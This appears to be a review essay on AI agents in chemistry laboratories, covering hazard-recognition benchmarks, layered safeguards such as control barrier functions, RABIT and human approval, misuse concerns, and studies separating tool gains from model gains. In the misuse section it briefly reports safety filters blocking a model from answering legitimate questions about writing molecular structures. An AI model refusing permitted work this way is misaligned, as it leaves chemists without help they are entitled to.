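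### LabSafety Bench and the case for an imperfect checker

Yujun Zhou and colleagues built LabSafety Bench to test whether language models, including some that accept images, can recognize laboratory hazards and judge risks. It has multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions about realistic laboratory situations. Radpour (2026) reports in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that no model scored above 70% on identifying hazards, and that Zhou and colleagues concluded the models were unsafe for work such as designing experiments. They also surveyed researchers, over 30% of whom had moderate to high trust in the models' suggestions.

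Radpour thinks this conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that misses 30% of hazards can still help a person who misses different ones. Suppose a researcher catches 80% of hazards and a model catches 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a hazard 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), so together they catch 94%. For a tired researcher who catches only 50%, adding the model raises the total to 85%. These figures are illustrative, but Radpour also cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

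This result depends heavily on the model and the researcher making independent errors. If the model misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the pair still catches only 80%. People may also pay less attention once they have a checker. With independent errors, though, the researcher's own catch rate would have to fall from 80% to below about 33% before the pair caught fewer hazards than the researcher had caught alone.

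I find the more serious difficulty to be the model's role.

Radpour's argument is about a model that reviews a person's plan. When the model writes the plan instead, the person has to catch the model's omissions, and having the same model reread the plan is a poor substitute for an independent check.

### Recognizing hazards from a robot's cameras

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, March 2026) tested somewhat newer models. It used a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a separate open-ended test, they had to list what was unsafe, identify the hazards this created and write a safe plan, which could mean stopping to alert someone or refusing the task. People with relevant training took the same tests.

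| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| Overlap with the experts' lists of unsafe factors | 87.8% | 36.8% | 38.2% |
| Overlap with the experts' lists of hazards | 87.2% | 23.8% | 30.5% |
| Plans that matched the experts' plans | 85.4% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Risk level correct on the more dangerous tasks | 94.5% | 67.1% | 77.1% |
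| Overall score on the open-ended test | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of any model in the main results. Both models were weakest at naming hazards, but the overlap figures suggest that they missed more than they did. Overlap is the number of items on both the model's and the experts' lists divided by the number on either, so missing hazards and extra warnings both lower it. GPT-5.2 named 70.4% of the unsafe factors on the experts' lists, but only 41.8% of the factors it named were on those lists.

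Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in 32.9% of the more dangerous tasks, while people did so in 5.5%. They also found that models tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is a serious handicap in a chemistry laboratory.

A language-model judge again scored plans too highly. GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 for being workable and safe, close to the 88.4 it gave people's plans, although only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts'. A safe plan can differ from the experts' plan, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the score and the match rate. The strongest models tested date from late 2025, so today's models may do considerably better.

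### Agents that act, and accidents so far

The LABSHIELD models answered questions but didn't control the robot. *Chemist Eye* describes a system in which a model that accepts images monitors a laboratory for fires, accidents and people without protective equipment. When it detects a danger, the system sounds warnings, messages the staff and tries to steer mobile robots away. On data from a real laboratory with three mobile robots, its performance reached 88% for spotting possible hazards and 95% for deciding what to do. That makes it useful as an additional alarm, but not good enough to replace a smoke detector.

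Models can also miss a problem that shows only in several readings taken together. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. The models were nearly perfect when one sensor passed its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high but still below their limits. In a reactor, temperature and pressure rising together could be an early sign that a reaction is running out of control, and an operator would want to know before either reached its limit.

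There appears to be no public record of an accident caused by a procedure that a language model wrote, although a limited search could easily miss one. Near misses are even harder to find. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines a near miss as any incident with the potential to become an accident, including an unexpected reaction or an equipment failure. The university shares a report on its safety website only if the person who filed it agrees.

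Code written by people has caused accidents in automated laboratories. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis et al., 2024) reports that the glass door of a dosing device at the University of British Columbia's Hein Lab broke more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. A model could easily leave out the same command. Much of the chemistry that agents have run so far has been fairly mild, but *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safety needs to become central as automated laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes.

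### Five safeguards and what they miss

Suppose a model adapts a procedure from a 10-milliliter vial to a 10-liter vessel. It correctly multiplies every quantity by 1,000 but leaves the addition time for the last reagent at ten minutes. The reaction then releases heat faster than the larger vessel can lose it.

A prompt that tells the model to look for hazards is the weakest safeguard, because the model may not follow it and can't warn anyone about the heat problem if it doesn't recognize it. Prompts do help, though. When Sun and colleagues removed the safety rules from the prompts for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, safety performance fell substantially.

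Looking up each ingredient in a safety data sheet is more dependable than relying on the model's memory. The sheet would show that a solvent is flammable or that a reagent needs good ventilation, but it wouldn't normally give the heat released when these ingredients react in a 10-liter vessel. A compound that nobody has made before has no sheet.

A rule-based check can block a plan before it runs. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a framework for laboratory agents that checks each plan in a simulated copy of the bench. Its rules cover container capacity, the space around equipment, maximum stirring speeds and which chemicals must not be mixed. Such rules would stop an agent from mixing bleach with acid or overfilling a flask.

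The scaled-up procedure could pass all of these checks. The liquid fits in the vessel, and the rules have to allow the ingredients to be mixed because the reaction depends on it. A table of compatible pairs doesn't show how much heat a permitted pair will release at a given rate of addition. It may also omit pairs that are harmless but useless together, which could include the ingredients that spoiled the first nitrogen-deletion screen.

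Hard limits in the instrument, like those in a Model Hardware Standard driver, apply no matter what the model writes. But a limit on the hotplate won't help when the reaction itself is producing the heat. In that case, the controller needs to slow the pump in response to the mixture's temperature.

*Safe-SDL* proposes doing this with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far a system is from an unsafe state. For a mixture that must stay below 80 °C, a simple choice is h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature. The controller then enforces this rule:

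dh/dt ≥ −γh, which means that T may rise no faster than γ(80 − T)

The constant γ determines how strictly the controller limits warming. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the mixture can warm by at most 5 °C a minute at 30 °C, 1 °C a minute at 70 °C and 0.1 °C a minute at 79 °C. If the agent's command sets a pump speed that would break the rule, the controller substitutes the closest speed that wouldn't. Otherwise it leaves the command unchanged.

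Having a controller stop the pump when the temperature rises would probably make the ten-minute addition safe by stretching it out. It could still fail if the reaction starts slowly, because the temperature would barely rise at first and the pump would keep running. A large amount of unreacted reagent would then collect in the vessel, and once the reaction took off, stopping the pump would be too late to control it. The controller also needs a good model of the reaction and enough cooling to act on the model's predictions.

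Safety limits built into individual devices also don't prevent problems between devices. A robot arm's software may stop the arm from hitting the floor but not from hitting another arm. RABIT, a tool from Wattoo and colleagues, therefore checks every command against rules for the whole bench, such as a ban on moving an arm into a device whose door is closed.

To test RABIT, a colleague edited working scripts to include 16 mistakes an inexperienced programmer might make. RABIT caught eight at first, 12 after improvements and 13 with the help of a simulator. The 12 included all six mistakes that could have broken expensive equipment. The first version missed a collision between two arms because each arm had its own coordinate system. It also let an experiment continue after an arm had failed to pick up its vial, because no sensor could detect the missing vial. Wattoo and colleagues warn that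 these rates may not reflect ordinary use. Stopping an experiment can also be dangerous, for instance if an arm is left holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it.

RABIT gave no false alarms in these tests. Radpour regards a false alarm as a minor inconvenience compared with a missed hazard, but false alarms can also cause missed hazards by leading people to switch off the warning system. Staff at another laboratory in British Columbia told Wattoo and colleagues that they had stopped using safety sensors, partly because of false alarms.

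Human approval comes last because a person can notice a danger that no rule covers. *PUDA* (2026), a harness for automated laboratories, lets an agent choose from reviewed device commands but not rewrite the code behind them. For riskier actions, such as heating a reactor or applying a voltage, the agent can explain its plan and wait for permission. In the Chan–Lam campaign, chemists reviewing the plans removed the solvent DMSO. OpenAI doesn't describe this as a safety decision, but a reviewer can catch problems such as unwanted reactions between ingredients.

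A chemist who has worked with large vessels would probably question the ten-minute addition, but one who has worked only with vials might not, and nothing in the text would prompt them to. Approval also means less as the number of decisions grows, because nobody can read thousands of well recipes with equal care. People can also bypass their own rules, as the researcher in Toronto did by raising the injection limit without a new approval. Liu and colleagues argue that autonomy should come from defining where an agent may act. They suggest testing their safeguards next on sample preparation, which would be a harder test because mistakes there can expose people to chemicals.

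### Deliberate misuse

Someone could also ask an agent to help make something harmful. The Coscientist and ChemCrow papers both raise this concern, and Tang and colleagues argue that safeguards should come before autonomy. Agents add to the concern because they can combine searching, planning and access to equipment, so the base model's refusal shouldn't be the only barrier. Screening against lists, as ChemCrow does, is useful for known substances but weaker for new ones.

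Developers now combine several safeguards. OpenAI says it limited the Chan–Lam project to ordinary medicinal chemistry and designed the system to refuse harmful requests. The model had also undergone evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, and chemists kept control of the physical laboratory. The project didn't test whether the system could help with harmful work, so its results are not evidence for or against that risk. Anthropic is developing further protections against physical misuse before it makes the Model Hardware Standard open source. Such protections can also hinder legitimate chemistry. For example, safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering some questions about writing molecular structures.

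## How much comes from the tools and how much from the model

An agent's results come from its base model, tools and harness together, so a good result doesn't show which part deserves the credit. To measure what the tools contribute, researchers would need a weaker and a stronger model, and would have to run each with and without the same tools on the same tasks. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

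| | Without tools | With tools | Benefit of tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Stronger model | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

Here the benefit shrinks as the model improves, because the stronger model can already do some of what the tools do. If it scored 80% without tools, the benefit would vanish. The benefit can also grow with a stronger model. Suppose a complicated simulator raises the weaker model's score from 20% to 30% and the stronger model's from 25% to 85%. The benefit then rises from 10 points to 60, because only the stronger model can operate the simulator properly.

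Even with all four scores, there is no unique way to divide the credit between the tools and the model. In the table, the best system scores 60 points more than the worst. If a team adds the tools first, the tools account for 50 of those points and the better model for 10. If it upgrades the model first, the model accounts for 40 and the tools for 20. Averaging the two orders, which is only a convention, gives the tools 35 points and the model 25.

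Most studies fill in only part of such a table. The comparison of ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 covered one model. ChemBench, which Mirza and colleagues published in 2025, compares models with chemists on a fixed set of questions. It is a useful measure of chemical knowledge, but a model that beats chemists on these questions might gain a lot or nothing from tools.

### The case for the tools

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an agent with 29 tools, many of them new or repaired versions of ChemCrow's. They ran it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with the same models without tools. The tests covered 14 types of specialized task, with 50 examples of each, and general questions from three sets of exam-style problems.

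| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a molecule from its SMILES | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Work one step back from a product | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Predict side effects | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| High school and college questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
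| College calculations | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

On the four specialized tasks, the two models score nearly the same once they have the tools. The best specialized programs, run without a language model, scored 78% on predicting products, 42% on working backwards from a product to its starting materials, and 70% on predicting side effects, exactly the same as GPT-4o with tools. The agent was evidently passing each question to the right program and reporting the answer, so the chemical predictions came from the tools, although choosing the right program takes some skill.

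A model can still get the wrong answer when it has a good tool. On one toxicity task, GPT-4o with tools scored 82%, while Claude with the same tools scored only 58%. In another case, GPT-4o called a predictor that correctly returned a low probability (7.85%) that a compound was toxic. GPT-4o then called a second tool, which searches PubChem, and accepted its opposite, incorrect answer.

Tools lowered the scores on most of the general questions. A chemist helped classify the GPT-4o agent's mistakes. Tool errors made up over 99% of the 102 mistakes on specialized tasks, while reasoning errors made up over 90% of the 64 mistakes on the high school and college questions.

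One of those questions asked what remains after 1.0 gram of rubidium reacts with 1.0 gram of bromine. The agent correctly calculated that there were 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine, and that this much rubidium needs only 0.00585 moles of bromine, which means some bromine is left over. The calculator's arithmetic was correct, but the model misread the comparison and concluded that the bromine runs out first.

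Yu and colleagues suspect that managing tools distracts the model from the problem. The prompt also matters. With five worked examples in the prompt, Claude scored 82.9% on the high school and college questions with tools and 78.6% without tools, so the earlier loss became a small gain. GPT-4o still did slightly worse with tools.

The comparison in *ChemToolAgent* can't separate the information a tool returns from the effects of working in a loop. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, did this with six small and medium-sized open models and 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many non-hydrogen atoms one contains. In one version, the tools looked normal but always returned "no information". In another, the prompt included the tool's answer, so the model didn't have to call anything. These are the results for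 three of the models:

| Model | Reasoning only | Tools that return nothing | Working tools | Answer already in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 44% | 92% | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 51% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55% | 49% | 100% | 100% |

The gain came from the information, since the loop without it did slightly worse than reasoning alone. Phi-4 could almost always use the tool's answer when it had one, but it often failed to call the tool. The wording of the question also affected how often some models called a tool. Qwen3-8B answered one question correctly under four wordings, but under the fifth it tried to count the atoms itself instead of calling the tool and got the answer wrong.

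This was an ideal case for tools, because the same software supplied both the tools and the answer key. All six models did worse with tools than with reasoning alone on questions about financial tables, where the tools returned only values that the model still had to combine.

### The case for the model

The models in those two studies were either old or fairly small. Reasoning models can do some of the work that tools did for earlier models. *AutoLabs* uses five experiments to test 20 versions of an agent system that turns a request into a procedure for a liquid handler. On the four harder experiments, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini reduced the error in the chemical amounts by 75% for a single agent and 83% for a team of agents.

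*AutoLabs* also reports that agents using o3-mini throughout rarely called the calculation tools. For the other agents, the tools helped with two experiments and hurt in a third, where an agent needed the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution but gave the tool only the name "ammonia", so the tool returned the wrong concentration. Having an agent review the whole procedure cut the errors by more than half in most versions. Part of that improvement probably came from the model rather than the harness, because the review used a reasoning model.

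In a larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the model's contribution with the harness's. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses and eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. They also measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions and used it to help predict the agents' success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

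Tools may still contribute a lot. Every agent working on a task had the same tools, so the tools can't explain the differences between agents, however essential they are. The two harnesses were also very similar. The model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in one and in a structured format in the other.

A bigger change to the harness can have a bigger effect. *PRISM* (2026) used several models to write protocols for a form of PCR, and compared a single agent with a team of agents that divided up searching, planning, criticism and validation. The team's protocols were more accurate.

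Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents much stronger help by starting them partway through a successful run. In routine computational work, one or two correct steps were enough to improve the results. In identifying molecules from spectra, identifying ions in solution and planning syntheses, the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. This is better evidence that the model matters than the 1.5% figure, because it shows that a good start didn't make up for weak reasoning later.

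Newer models still perform very differently when given the same laboratory. In *ChemDeduce*, Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same simulated laboratory and asked each to identify 200 unlabeled chemicals. The models requested tests in ordinary language and had up to ten rounds per chemical. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 67.33%, Qwen3.8-Max 60.67% and Kimi K3 23.83%.

Kimi K3 followed the laboratory's rules in 79.53% of its operations, compared with 71.88% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it identified fewer than half as many chemicals. In 60.17% of its attempts, it used up all its rounds without giving a valid answer. The models weren't told the exact round limit, so the scores partly reflect how soon each one tends to stop. Raising the limit to 20 rounds helped the three weakest models, but raising it to 30 added little.

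On average, 42.5% of the wrong identifications came before the evidence was sufficient, and 37.3% contradicted evidence the model already had. A better instrument wouldn't fix either problem. The models still needed the laboratory, because they started with only the sample's appearance and whether it was solid or liquid. Cai and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out contamination, instrument drift and visual cues, so it may understate how much good equipment and careful handling matter.

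### When the model improves and the tool stays the same

The study closest to the four-way comparison is *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026). It has 200 multiple-choice questions on water chemistry that people would normally answer with PHREEQC, a program that calculates which substances dissolve, react or settle out in water. The model had to write the program's input file, run it and find the right number in the output. In one version, the model received an outline of the output and requested specific sections. In the other, it received the output directly, up to 100,000 characters.

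| Model | Without tools | With PHREEQC, outline | With PHREEQC, direct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Here, stronger models gain more from the tools. With the outline, PHREEQC added 15 points for GPT-5.1 and 45.5 for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.1 had scored higher without tools. The scores without tools are a poor guide to ability because they are close to what guessing would achieve (always choosing the most common correct letter would score 31.5%). Asking the five stronger models to reason at length changed their scores by no more than 8 points, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 140 times as much text.

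Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse with the outline than without any tools because it did not answer 150 of the 200 questions. Its score doubled when it received the output directly. A small change in the harness can therefore determine whether a tool helps or hurts a weaker model.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the models also got some questions wrong with the simulator that they had answered correctly without it. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 14 of its 84 correct answers, and GPT-5.1 lost 32 of its 78. We would expect about as many losses if the earlier correct answers had been lucky guesses. Opus answered 16.5% of all questions wrongly with the outline, and 16.5% of 84 is about 14. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives about 36. The losses are therefore weak evidence that the tools interfered with knowledge the models already had.

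For other tasks, a stronger model makes the tool unnecessary. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a search for engineering questions that models can't answer without simulation software. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 left 256 candidates unsolved, but GPT-5.5 solved 121 of them without the software, though only 49 with reasoning turned off. With the software, GPT-5.5 solved 130 of the other 135. A question that seems to require a tool may therefore need only a better model or more reasoning, and any list of such questions will go out of date.

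A model's skill with tools is also distinct from its general ability. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use chemistry tools. It scored 91.8% overall on six types of chemistry task, higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored with a standard tool loop. GPT-5.5 often made too few tool calls to solve the problem. A model therefore contributes partly by calling tools when they are needed, and developers can train a small model to do this well.

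### What a better model could replace

Tools contribute several different things, and some are much easier for a model to take over than others.

| Contribution | Example | Could a better model replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Looking up a compound, a price or a robot command | Partly, for facts that are well known and don't change |
| Exact calculation | Converting grams to moles, or simulating water chemistry | Often for short calculations, much less for long simulations |
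| Prediction | Predicting the product of a reaction | Yes, if its predictions are more accurate than the program's |
| Physical action | Moving a liquid or heating a flask | No, although people can do it instead of robots |
| Feedback | Measuring a yield or returning an error message | No, but it may need fewer experiments |

The reasoning models of 2025 could name some molecules that earlier agents had to look up, but any model still needs an outside source for a reagent's current price.

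Even when a model can do a calculation itself, it isn't always worth replacing the tool that does it. A program for molecular weights is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same answer every time. A strong model is better used to make sure that the program receives the right compound. In the *AutoLabs* example, more careful arithmetic wouldn't have shown that "ammonia" meant a 28% solution.

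Language models can compete most easily with the tools that make predictions, because those tools are themselves trained models that make mistakes. ether0 has already beaten one of them, the Molecular Transformer, at predicting reaction products. If general models reach ether0's level, they could replace a tool that accounted for most of ChemToolAgent's ability on the same kind of task.

Feedback is different because it can give the agent information that neither the model nor its developers had. A better model than GPT-5.4 might have predicted the benefit of TEMPO, but chemists would still have needed the experiment to check the prediction.

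### Repeating the same experiment

The full four-way comparison is difficult to run in a physical laboratory because no two runs start from exactly the same state. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a simulator that can restart an experiment exactly. Researchers assemble a simulated laboratory from parts such as a reaction, a distillation and a measuring instrument. The agent sees the available operations and the results, but not the laws that produce those results.

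The researchers can then change one hidden law and leave everything visible the same. In one case, they changed how a product divides between two liquids that don't mix, replacing K with K^1.75. For example, suppose K is the ratio of the product's concentration in the first liquid to its concentration in the second, and the liquids have equal volumes. If K is 4, the first liquid holds 80% of the product. Under the changed law, the ratio would be 4^1.75, or about 11.3, and the first liquid would hold about 92%.

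An agent that relies on remembered chemistry might plan the same extraction in both versions, while one that learns from its measurements should change its plan. Running a weaker and a stronger model in both versions, with and without one instrument, would show how much each model gains from that instrument's feedback.

Qiu and colleagues have so far tested the ChemWorld simulator but have not compared agents in it. They ran six pairs of experiments, changing one law in each pair, and the results moved in the expected direction every time. One agent also completed a 15-action experiment without an error. The simulated instruments don't represent particular real devices, so a model's advantage in ChemWorld would still need to be confirmed in a physical laboratory.
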